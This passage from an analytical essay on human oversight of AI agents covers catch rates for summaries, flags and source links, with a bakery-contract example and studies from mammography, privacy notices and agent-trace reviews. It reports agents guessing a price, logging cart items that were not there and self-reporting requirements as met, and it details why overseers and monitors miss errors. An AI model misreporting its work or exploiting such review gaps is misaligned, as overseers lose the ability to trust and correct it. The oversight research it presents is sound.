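A summary shifts the difficulty of catching a harmful passage from the second step in the chain of probabilities to the first. The overseer will probably look at everything in a 500-word text, but the harmful passage may not be in it. Let *g* be the probability that a general summary mentions the passage. With the same recognition and action rates as before, an overseer who reads the whole summary has a catch rate of 0.54*g*, compared with 0.54 × 0.05 for half an hour with the full record. The summary therefore does better whenever *g* is above 5%. Even a summary that left out nine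 in ten harmful passages would double the catch rate from 2.7% to 5.4%, which is a good reason to want summaries but still very low.

### One clause in a supplier's terms

Suppose a bakery that sells nut-free bread asks an agent to choose a flour supplier. The agent recommends one whose terms are 20,000 words long. A 40-word clause lets the supplier substitute flour "of comparable grade" from another mill without notice, and one of the supplier's other mills also grinds almonds.

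A general summary of 200 words would cover the price, the minimum order, delivery, payment and the length of the contract, and most buyers would call it good. Summarising software is designed to keep what is important rather than to give each passage space in proportion to its length, which would leave the substitution clause less than half a word. But without further instructions, it selects by what usually matters in such documents, and that doesn't usually include a substitution clause.

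*OmitEHR* (2026), a system that looks for omissions in AI-written summaries of hospital records, defines importance explicitly. It counts a sentence as omitted if the sentence is *salient* but not *covered*. Salience is the probability that a clinician would include the sentence's content in a summary of that record, which the software learns to estimate from clinicians' past summaries. This makes sense in a hospital, where many clinicians have summarised similar cases for similar readers. Software trained the same way on other bakeries' contract summaries would probably give the substitution clause a low score, because few of those bakeries had a reason to care about it.

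Suppose someone at the bakery asks whether the supplier can change where the flour comes from without telling them. The clause covers exactly that, so a search has a good chance of finding it, and the software can show the original 40 words instead of a paraphrase. The greater risk is that nobody asks the question, but a search could also miss the clause if the contract never mentions substitution and simply defines "product" to include flour from affiliated mills.

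Let *k* be the probability that someone names the risk, and *r* the probability that the search then finds the clause. If the buyer otherwise relies on the general summary, the probability that the clause reaches them is about

*kr* + (1 − *k*)*g*.

With *k* = 0.5, *r* = 0.9 and *g* = 0.1, this is 0.50, five times the figure for the general summary alone. A perfect search would raise it only to 0.55. If the buyer thought harder about what could go wrong and so raised *k* to 0.75, the figure would be 0.70. A broader request, such as a list of every term that lets the supplier change something on its own, would help a buyer who hadn't thought of mills, though the list would also include price changes and delivery dates.

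The bakery could also read part of the document itself. In half an hour, a buyer can read about 36% of a 20,000-word document. Starting at a random page, the buyer would be more likely to come across the clause than by relying on a summary with *g* = 0.1. General summaries have the biggest advantage when the text is far too long to sample.

None of this helps if the summariser misunderstands the clause. The agent that recommended the supplier read the same contract, and may have taken "comparable grade" to mean nothing important would change. If the same model writes the summary, it may well make the same mistake and report that the supplier guarantees the grade of its flour. The buyer could then easily mistake the agreement between the recommendation and the summary for confirmation.

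### What happened when regulators shortened disclosures

Regulators have long tried to get important facts to people who won't read a full contract, with mixed results. How the successes differ from the failures matters for summaries.

*Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) tested the techniques that lawmakers and interest groups recommend for privacy notices. For the study, a market research firm surveyed people about risky sexual behaviour, supposedly to help develop medical treatments. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, each respondent saw one of six versions of the same privacy policy. One version used all the recommended techniques, including clear titles, concrete examples and active language, and one used none. A control group saw a blank screen.

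The format of the privacy policy had little or no effect on what people understood, what they expected their rights to be or how much they were willing to reveal. The policy's terms were terrible, and the best-practice version told respondents outright that the researchers would sell their data and give it to insurance companies. Chilton reported that people "were very pleased with our policy", and that the group shown a blank screen was pleased too. Ben-Shahar was already a known critic of disclosure, so he and Chilton circulated a draft of the paper before they collected the data, to make the results more credible.

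These respondents may not have read the notice, but the University of Chicago Law School also describes an experiment with evidence that people had read closely. Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler showed 1,441 social media and email users either vague or explicit excerpts from Facebook's and Google's policies. The wording made no measurable difference to what people thought they had agreed to. Strahilevitz attributes this to lay readers drawing on what they already believe about companies. An overseer who already trusts an agent might read a plainly worded warning in a summary the same way.

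Tests of mortgage forms show that simplification can improve understanding. Ben-Shahar (2017) was therefore too sweeping in telling members of the American Congress that lawmakers had tried it for decades and that it had failed. Lacko and Pappalardo (2007), in *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, tested the forms then in use against a new three-page form, with 819 recent borrowers. The new form summarised the key costs on the first page and gave details on the other two. Borrowers answered 61% of the questions correctly with the old forms and 80% with the new one. The share who couldn't identify the total up-front charges fell from 87% to 22%. Kleimann Communication Group's *Know Before You Owe* (2013) later tested different forms with 858 participants and found a similar improvement, from 59.3% to 76.2% of answers correct.

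In both cases, somebody had worked out the important questions beforehand. Lacko and Pappalardo chose which costs to include by studying how mortgages work, what deceptive lenders had hidden in past cases and what confused borrowers in interviews. For the later test, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator, built the questionnaire around nine topics that researchers and consumer advocates considered critical. Each question also named a cost or a term, so people knew what to look for, which is help that a borrower at home doesn't get. Even with that help, 30% of borrowers in the earlier test missed a large balloon payment (a lump sum due later in the loan) whichever form they used, although the new form highlighted it.

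The evidence from actual borrowing is weaker. In the CFPB's *Integrated Mortgage Disclosures Under the Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act* (2020), people who took out mortgages after the new forms came in were more likely to call the forms easy to understand, but loan officers said customers found the new forms harder to follow. These borrowers were also more likely to apply to more than one lender, but most still applied to only one. The CFPB warns that the survey of borrowers can't show that the forms caused these changes.

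Restaurant hygiene grades, one of the successes that Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept, reduce an inspection to a single letter. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that after Los Angeles County introduced the grades in 1998, inspection scores rose, customers responded to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%.

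The last of these findings is now in doubt. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, showed that southern California had a severe salmonella outbreak in the years before the grades, so admissions were already falling. The original method also found the same "effect" in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion but accepted that the fall in Los Angeles was not significant compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customers. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a newer study of San Francisco restaurants, supports an effect on customers. It found that posting hygiene scores on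 Yelp cut purchase intentions by 12% for restaurants with low scores, relative to those with higher ones.

A hygiene grade can be short because nearly every diner wants to know the same thing. Leslie told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that a single grade for a health insurer would mean different things to different people, because some customers want the lowest price and others the best care. Insurers might also adjust their behaviour to earn good grades, even if the criteria weren't the best ones for customers.

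Almost any bakery customer would want to know about hygiene, and almost any overseer would want to know whether the agent spent money, deleted files, sent data to someone outside the organisation or left part of the task undone. A designer can put the answers about the agent in the same place in every summary, and can take them from the software's record of actions instead of the agent's description. But only a few customers need to know whether their flour could come from a mill that grinds almonds, and no standard form would include that question unless the bakery added it.

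### Accurate summaries with parts missing

A summary could be fluent, highly rated and free of invented statements and still leave out something important, such as a substitution clause. Many people nonetheless consider summarization largely solved now that language models write fluent summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) traces this view to three observations: people tend to prefer the models' summaries to human ones, AI judges rate them higher, and they contain fewer invented statements.

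Model-written summaries can score well on accuracy. In *SciZoom* (2026), two specialists checked 223 statements that a model had written about the contributions of 50 scientific papers against the papers themselves. The papers fully supported 91.7% of the statements and partly supported the rest. In automated checks of several models' summaries at different lengths, contradictions made up 0.4% or less. These tests cover only what a summary contains, so they can't measure how much of the paper it leaves out.

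Omissions are harder to check, because they leave no sentence in the summary to compare with the source. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, replace one fact in the source with others of the same type, leave the summary unchanged, and measure how much this affects the probability that a language model assigns to the summary. The probability should change more if the summary contains the fact than if it omits it. The method is promising, but someone first has to choose the fact to test.

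A summary can also keep a finding and drop the conditions attached to it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broader than the original if it did any of the following:

- dropped a number or restriction, so that a result about certain patients became a result about patients in general;
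- changed the past tense to the present, so that "did not increase" became "does not increase";
- turned a description into a recommendation.

One abstract reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks, compared with a placebo, in young people with type 2 diabetes who were receiving particular treatments or none. Llama 3.3 summarised this as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo comparison, and it called the drug safe, which the original conclusion had not.

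The results varied greatly by model. Broad conclusions were more common in summaries by ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 than in the original abstracts, by 26 to 73 percentage points depending on the prompt. For the Claude models, the difference was between −1 and 20 points. In a comparison based on 100 medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in summaries by three GPT and DeepSeek models as in summaries that experts had written for other doctors.

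Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the overall odds that a summary would contain a broad conclusion. DeepSeek's excess of broad conclusions over the originals rose from 26 to 67 points, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4. An overseer therefore can't assume that asking for an accurate summary will produce one.

Not all of these changes do harm. A change of tense is often trivial, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the broader conclusions were true. They tested their newest models in March 2025, so current ones may well do better. But dropped conditions could hurt the bakery. If a certificate states that samples from one mill contained no nuts in March, a summary that calls the supplier's flour nut-free leaves out the mill, the date and the fact that the test covered only samples.

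*Not too long do read* (2025) tested very short summaries of scientific papers and found that they varied widely in length and could be harder to read than the abstracts they replaced.

### Three studies of people checking an agent's work

To learn whether summaries help people catch more mistakes, researchers have to test people using them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three such studies at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. It shows the user a *trace*, a record of its steps and stated reasons, along with screenshots and short summaries of groups of steps.

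In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the results were wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to compare the prices of annual aquarium passes and daily tickets. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. Another said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't using the official website.

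Participants found the log long and repetitive, and it could also be wrong. In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the browser showed only two. An accurate summary of that log would have repeated the error.

For the next study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. The first was a flowchart of the sequence of steps. The second explained the answer in prose, with links to the relevant screenshots. The third listed the requirements that the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the earlier study, looked at finished tasks and decided whether the answers were correct. They always had access to the full trace.

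| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. The flowchart showed little except the process, which may be why it did worst. A sensible plan to look up a price, multiply it and compare the totals can still produce a wrong answer if the agent guessed the price.

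The percentages make the ranking look much more certain than it is. They correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so each display beat the next-worst by three judgements. Even if we treat every judgement as independent, the 95% confidence intervals for the flowchart (about 22% to 59%) and the requirements list (about 45% to 81%) overlap. Each display also had its own set of tasks, only two of them with wrong answers, so the requirements list may have had easier tasks. People also spent almost twice as long on wrong answers with the requirements list as with the citations.

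The final study was a fairer comparison. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the requirements and assumptions to the original trace and linked each to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants used both this interface and the original, with the order and tasks balanced. They had about five minutes for each answer and could use the web freely. Accuracy was 72.9% with the original interface and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48.

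Those two judgements were both about right answers. Participants saw 24 right answers and 24 wrong ones with each interface. They rejected two of the right answers with the original interface and none with the new one, while the published averages imply that they caught 13 of the wrong answers with each. In terms of the definition of meaningful review, the catch rate *h* stayed at 0.54 and the false alarm rate *f* fell from 0.08 to zero.

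With the new interface, people took 230 seconds on average when they caught a wrong answer, compared with 271 with the old one. But when they missed one, their confidence in their judgement was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6 with the old interface. A more confident overseer has less reason to look again or ask a colleague, though the researchers didn't test whether people behaved that way.

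One possible cause is the green tick beside each completed requirement. The researchers filled in the list by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a tick. One participant said the tick made the system seem completely confident.

The study had only twelve participants, too few to draw firm conclusions. The confidence result rests on 11 missed errors with each interface, and its margin of error only just excludes the possibility of no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 54% to 65%, a study would need about 310 judgements of wrong answers with each interface, and this one had 24. The new design may therefore be moderately better or worse at exposing errors than it appeared. The participants also worked in technology and had been asked to judge every answer, so ordinary customers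 might catch fewer errors.

### Listing assumptions, gaps and departures

The best defense of summaries is that most could be improved by changing what they include. A summary that describes what the agent did leads readers to judge whether the process sounds sensible. A more useful one would list what the agent assumed, what it couldn't find and where the result departs from the request. In the aquarium task, a line saying that the agent had estimated the youth price would have pointed readers directly to the most common error.

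Participants' comments support this. Many praised the lists of assumptions, and two used them to find errors. One participant preferred the requirements list because it showed what the agent couldn't find, whereas the other displays conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any". The aquarium task also shows why a person needs to check some assumptions. Daily ticket prices varied, and of the three people who noticed, one wanted to use the average, one the highest price and one the weekend price. The agent couldn't have known which to choose, but a summary that mentioned its choice would have let each of them correct it.

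However, the interface in the final study already listed assumptions and marked requirements as met, unknown or contradicted, and people caught no more errors with it. The study may understate the value of such lists, because each task had one accepted answer and participants expected the assumptions to be more useful in everyday work. But participants tended to check what was easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere, so a longer list could give them more easy things to check.

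An agent also can't list an assumption it doesn't recognise as one. If it took "comparable grade" to mean the flour would be the same in every way that matters, it would have no reason to mention the clause. An empty list is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Two participants in the final study were rightly suspicious when the list was short.

A better list would start from what the overseer expects. *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes a similar approach for contracts. Sellers would have to survey their customers regularly about the terms they expect. A term at least as good as the typical customer expected would be valid even in fine print, but a worse one would be valid only if the seller put it in a standard warning box. The box would stay short because it would leave out everything customers already assume correctly.

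For a single task, an overseer can do much the same with Mitchell and colleagues' pre-commitment. Before the agent starts, the bakery might write "no nuts" and "always the same mill". Software could then compare the supplier's terms with those two lines and quote any clause that conflicts. It should use the contract itself rather than the agent's account, which may contain the agent's mistakes. This replaces a general summary with a search for a named risk, but it has the same weakness, because the software can't check an expectation that nobody wrote down.

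The bakery or its software vendor can also test summaries directly, using the idea behind *COVERAGE-TRACE*. They would take several supplier contracts, make one copy of each with the substitution clause and one without, and have the software summarise each copy repeatedly. The share of summaries that mention the clause when it is present estimates *g* for clauses of that kind. If a buyer can't tell from the summaries which contracts contain the clause, reading the summaries more carefully won't help.

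## Whether flags bring attention to the right passage

Searching for specific risks misses the ones nobody thought to name. *Flags* could fill that gap, because software can read everything and mark the few passages or actions that someone should look at. But flags also affect what the reviewer does next, including how carefully they read everything that isn't flagged.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

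A flagging system scores each passage or action by how suspicious it looks and sends anything above a threshold to a person. Some systems block it without asking anyone. Breast cancer screening has a well-documented example. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied German software that scores each examination from 0 to 1. The developers set the threshold so that about 1.5% of examinations would trigger an alert.

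A harmful passage that scores below the threshold is a *missed case*, and a harmless one that scores above it is a *false alarm*. Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases but increases false alarms. The reviewer's workload depends mostly on the *share of flags that are correct*.

Suppose the 150,000-word record consists of 10,000 fifteen-word sentences, two of them harmful. A detector flags 95% of harmful sentences and 1% of harmless ones. On average, it produces these results:

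| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.9 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 0.1 | 9,898 |

Only about one flag in 54 is correct. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of harmful passages flagged and *a* the share of harmless ones flagged, then

share of flags correct = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*a*).

With *b* = 0.0002, *s* = 0.95 and *a* = 0.01, this is 1.9%. Perfect detection (*s* = 1) would raise it only to 2.0%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.001 would raise it to 16%.

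If a reviewer acts on 70% of the correct flags, the overall catch rate is 0.95 × 0.7, or 66.5%, compared with 2.7% for half an hour of unaided reading. If the reviewer also wrongly acts on 5% of the false alarms, they stop only five of the 9,998 harmless sentences. This easily counts as meaningful review, but the 70% is an assumption, and it has to hold for someone who may have just dismissed fifty false alarms in a row.

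The 95% also depends on what the detector was trained to find. Software trained to find planted instructions would probably miss the flour supplier's substitution clause, which is an ordinary contract term.

### Rare targets and frequent alerts

When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target that appeared in 50%, 10% or 1% of them, people missed 7%, 16% and 30% of the targets respectively, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022). Wolfe and Van Wert later proposed that when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report one. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes the misses mainly to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

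Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 images in one session, where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work, where cancer is rare, than in that session.

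Flags should reduce this problem, because with them one in 54 of the sentences a reviewer looks at is harmful, rather than one in 5,000. That is still close to the lowest rate Wolfe and colleagues tested, at which people missed 30% of targets. The assumption that a reviewer acts on 70% of correct flags is therefore plausible, although judging a sentence that software has flagged is a different task from searching a picture.

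Other remedies have a poor record. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including slower responses and searching in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of these, adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback, increased detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen each image. The canaries that Mitchell and colleagues suggest may therefore do little to raise reviewers' catch rate.

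Hospitals have long dealt with frequent alarms, such as the allergy warnings in prescribing software. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%. It argues that false alarms make overriding a habit, so doctors then overlook the warnings that matter.

But many of those overrides are probably correct. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 medication alerts and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. A doctor with perfect judgement would have overridden the other 93%. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often override, so the share of clinically relevant alerts may well be higher overall. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* makes the general point that an override isn't the same as fatigue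 or inattention, and advises managers to look at the reasons for overrides and what happened to the patients.

A more selective alert did better. This alert appears when a doctor prescribes a common type of painkiller to a patient whose genes slow the drug's breakdown. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 such alerts, or 63%. The yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024, so the alert didn't seem to lose its effect. Doctors accepted 40% of the alerts when the patient had taken this type of painkiller before, and the remaining figures imply a rate of 96% for everyone else. This difference suggests that doctors weren't overriding the alerts by reflex. They may have reasoned, rightly or wrongly, that a patient who had tolerated the drug once would tolerate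 it again.

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt analysed how ordinary users responded to more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about SSL, which encrypts connections. People heeded most of these warnings, perhaps because a browser warning covers the whole page and people usually lose little by leaving a suspicious site.

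Design can make a large difference too. Google later tested a new Chrome warning that used visual cues to promote the safe choice, and the share of people who heeded it rose by nearly 30 percentage points. The new design was much less successful at getting people to understand the warning. Compliance without understanding is useful when warnings are usually right, but if 53 flags in 54 are wrong, such a design would mostly make people stop harmless work.

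### What happens to the unflagged text

For decades, radiologists have used *computer-aided detection* (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. American regulators approved the first commercial system for mammograms in 1998, and by 2010 radiologists used CAD for about 74% of mammogram readings in the United States. But *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* reports that large studies of patient registries found no significant improvement in accuracy, and suggests that false prompts are to blame. Commercial systems produced an average of one or two false prompts per case. Because fewer than one case in 100 involves cancer, a radiologist would see at least 100 to 200 false prompts for every cancer.

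CAD can also make people worse at finding what it misses. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment by Alberdi and colleagues with cancers that the software had failed to mark. Readers with CAD identified 21% of them, and readers without it identified 46%.

Bernstein and colleagues found a similar effect with chest X-rays. They showed radiologists made-up AI results that wrongly labelled four X-rays of lung cancer "normal". The radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers without the AI results and between 20.7% and 33.0% with them, depending on how the results were shown. The analysis included only five radiologists, so each percentage is based on about 20 judgements. The radiologists were also more likely to agree with a false alarm when they believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's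 file. A reviewer who might later have to justify ignoring a flag has a similar reason to agree with it.

In that experiment, the software explicitly labeled an image as normal. Many flagging systems show no message for material they don't flag, and people may respond differently to that than to an explicit label. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested both approaches on 152 volunteers who weren't medical experts. Each viewed 300 mammograms, 10% of which showed cancer. Some saw a message only when the software suspected cancer, while others saw a verdict on every image, such as "Cancer Absent".

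People generally missed more of the cancers that the software hadn't flagged than of those it had, and this gap was larger when the software labeled every image. The group with the fewest misses saw a definite message, "Cancer Present", on suspicious images and nothing on the rest. The exception to the general pattern was the group that saw "Cancer Likely" on suspicious images and nothing on the rest. They missed more of the cancers with the message than of those without it, and Patterson and Kunar couldn't explain why. No group worked without the software, so the study can't show how much the absence of a message alone reduced people's vigilance. Still, it suggests that an interface for overseers should leave unflagged passages unmarked rather than give them labels such as "checked, no problems found".

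It also matters when people see the flags. Kunar had 20 students search mammograms under two conditions. In one, the marks appeared with the image. In the other, the students searched and answered first, then saw the marks and answered again. Searching first reduced misses overall, especially when the mark was in the wrong place, and didn't increase false alarms. When students in a separate experiment could choose whether to see the marks after their first answer, they looked only 34% of the time. So it seems best to show the marks automatically, but only after people have formed their own view. An overseer can't read 150,000 words before looking at the flags, but could judge a proposed action or a final answer before seeing them.

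The German screening software alerts the radiologist only after they have judged an examination unsuspicious, and only if the software rates it suspicious. Eisemann and colleagues report that radiologists saw alerts for 2,233 of the 260,739 women whose mammograms at least one radiologist read with the software. They changed their assessment in 1,077 of those cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every eleven alerts. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and radiologists using the software didn't call back more women for further tests.

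This is the best evidence that flags can work in routine use, though it has weaknesses. The radiologists chose when to use the software, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes it. Part of the increase came from a very early form of cancer that might never have caused harm. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

The software also labelled 59% of those examinations "normal", and radiologists read them in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 for examinations without a label. They found 20 cancers among them, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the comparison group, radiologists read with their usual software and didn't see the labels. They found 0.23 per 1,000 among the examinations the software had classified as normal. The label may have made radiologists less careful, but the comparison rests on only 45 cancers and the groups weren't randomly assigned.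 Even if the label caused the whole difference, that would be about 16 missed cancers, far fewer than the 204 diagnosed after alerts.

A detector may also miss the cases that people find hardest. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* tested what would happen if software flagged the 3% of Norwegian examinations with the highest scores. The flags would have covered 81.5% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, but only 19.0% of those that doctors diagnosed between screenings, after radiologists had found nothing. Some of these later cancers may not have been visible at the time. Flagging 19.0% of them is still a gain, but a detector's average score would overstate how well it makes up for human mistakes.

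### Evidence without a verdict

A flag can come with the software's conclusion, the evidence behind it, or both. In 2022, OpenAI researchers trained language models to critique summaries, and the critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. A later OpenAI critic, CriticGPT, beat individual people at finding errors. But *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) notes that a person working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

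Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, looked for conditions in which the combination does do better. They used 1,918 factual sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI checker searched the web for evidence and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of usable judgements that agreed with the most common one. The checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, while people working alone averaged 75.1%.

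The researchers then sent people only the 280 sentences on which the checker's confidence was 62% or lower. On these, the checker was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human votes for these sentences and the checker's judgements for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

They also tested nine kinds of help for people judging the uncertain sentences. Only showing the search results and selected quotations, without the checker's reasoning or verdict, clearly improved individual accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. People did better when the checker's hidden verdict was right, and no worse when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped even more when the checker was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong, so the overall gain disappeared. Showing arguments for both sides didn't help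 either, perhaps because people had about twice as much to read.

Combined accuracy reached 91.3% with the evidence and a majority vote. Practice may have contributed, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, people had improved so much that the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone. Help that suits new reviewers may therefore hinder experienced ones.

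The main limit of this approach is that people see only the cases the checker is unsure about. The published averages imply that the checker got about 236 sentences wrong, including about 125 of the 1,638 it was confident about. More than half of its errors therefore never reached a person, however good the evidence was.

### Finding the first mistake in an agent's record

Checking one sentence is much easier than finding where a long task went wrong. An agent may guess a ticket price at one step and treat it as a fact for the next ten steps. A flag on the final total would be correct, but the reviewer would still have to trace the error back to the guess.

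Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, tested whether models can locate such mistakes. They collected 2,790 records of agents doing web research, divided them into segments such as a search or a comparison, and marked the segments that contained harmful errors, not counting ordinary dead ends and tentative guesses. Their test used 1,000 records, which averaged 12 segments and each contained at least one error.

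Researchers compared models that only read an agent's record with models using a method called DRIFT. DRIFT lists the claims the agent makes, checks whether the record supports each one, and traces which later steps rely on the unsupported claims.

| | Error segments found, easy records | Error segments found, hard records | First error located, easy | First error located, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
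| GPT-5.4 alone | 34% | 23% | 22% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 with DRIFT | 63% | 36% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 22% | 13% | 16% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with DRIFT | 67% | 41% | 32% | 12% |

With DRIFT, between 63% and 69% of these two models' flags were correct. That share would be lower in ordinary use, because every record in the test contained an error, while about a third of the original 2,790 records had none. Newer models may do better than these two. But even the best result for hard records was finding the first error only about one time in eight.

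A flag can correctly identify an error that didn't change the outcome. Wang and colleagues found errors in 36.9% of the runs that ended in a correct answer. A reviewer who only wants to know whether the answer is right could spend a lot of time on mistakes that didn't affect it.

The researchers didn't test whether the flags help human reviewers, but their work in building the test shows that checking a flag properly can take much longer than reading the passage it marks. Two AI models proposed likely errors in each record, and seven human experts then spent more than 300 hours each checking them, or at least 45 minutes of expert time per record. The experts were labelling every error for a scientific benchmark, so an overseer who only has to decide whether to trust an answer could be quicker.

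### How many flags a person can check

In the German screening study, radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations the software classified as highly suspicious. If an overseer needs that long for each flag, they can check 18 in half an hour, but the detector in the earlier example produces 102. If the overseer picks 18 at random, the catch rate falls from 66.5% to about 12%. Checking the highest-scoring flags first would help, provided the harmful passages are among them.

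To get the list down to 18 flags while finding 95% of harmful sentences, the detector would have to flag only about 0.16% of harmless ones, or one in 600. About one flag in ten would then be correct, which is close to the rate in the German study. An overseer who can't get such a detector needs to spend more time reviewing flags or raise the threshold, which would make the detector miss more harmful passages.

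Each flag should also show the original passage and the relevant evidence. The bakery's flag should quote the substitution clause next to the fact that another of the supplier's mills grinds almonds. With only a label such as "high risk", the buyer would have to find the connection or trust the software without checking.

A flag also has to come early enough for the overseer to check it before the agent acts on the passage. An agent that averages 28 seconds a step would take three more steps while the overseer spends 99 seconds on one flag. Pausing the whole task for each of 102 flags would add almost three hours to 24 minutes of work. With a shorter list, the software could hold back only the actions that depend on a flagged passage. The bakery's agent could go on comparing delivery times while the software holds the order until the buyer has phoned the supplier about the almonds.

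## Whether marking sources helps people check or limits what text can do

The bakery's buyer can't check the flagged clause about substitute flour without knowing which document it came from. A *source mark* is a label that records where a piece of text came from. As a footnote or link, it lets a person go back to the original. Software can also use it to limit what the text can trigger, so that a web page can supply a price but can't order a payment. A link helps only if someone opens it and recognises a problem, while software can apply a label to every page without anyone looking.

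### How often people open a source

Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, recorded how readers of the English Wikipedia used its references over four weeks in 2019. On pages with at least one linked reference, readers clicked a reference in 0.29% of views (0.56% on computers and 0.13% on phones). Of the 24 million cited web addresses, 93% received no clicks during those four weeks.

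Many of those clicks probably weren't made to verify a claim. Readers clicked references more often in short articles than in comparable long ones (0.68% of views against 0.27%), and they favoured references about births, deaths and marriages. Piccardi and colleagues suggest that people turn to the references when an article doesn't contain what they want. If so, the share of readers who open a source to check a claim is even smaller than the share who click.

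People rarely open the sources that AI search summaries cite. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed 900 American adults' browsing records from March 2025. People clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1% of their visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. Pew reran the searches in April to see what the pages contained and collected at most three links per summary, so it may have missed some clicks. Summaries also appear more often for long questions, which could explain part of the difference between 8% and 15%.

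An overseer has more reason to check sources than someone who is browsing, but also has more of them to open. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) counted an average of 14.7 cited sources per answer from ChatGPT with web search, and between seven and nine from Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) studied Google's AI summaries for 3,481 medical questions. The summaries averaged 283 words and, when they cited anything, 8.5 sources. A summary of that length takes just over a minute to read, but reading all its sources would take another 36 minutes if each were 1,000 words long. The summaries were also more likely to cite nothing when the question was complex (10.6%) than when it was simple (4.2%), although readers might need sources most for complex questions.

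### Citations that raise trust unopened

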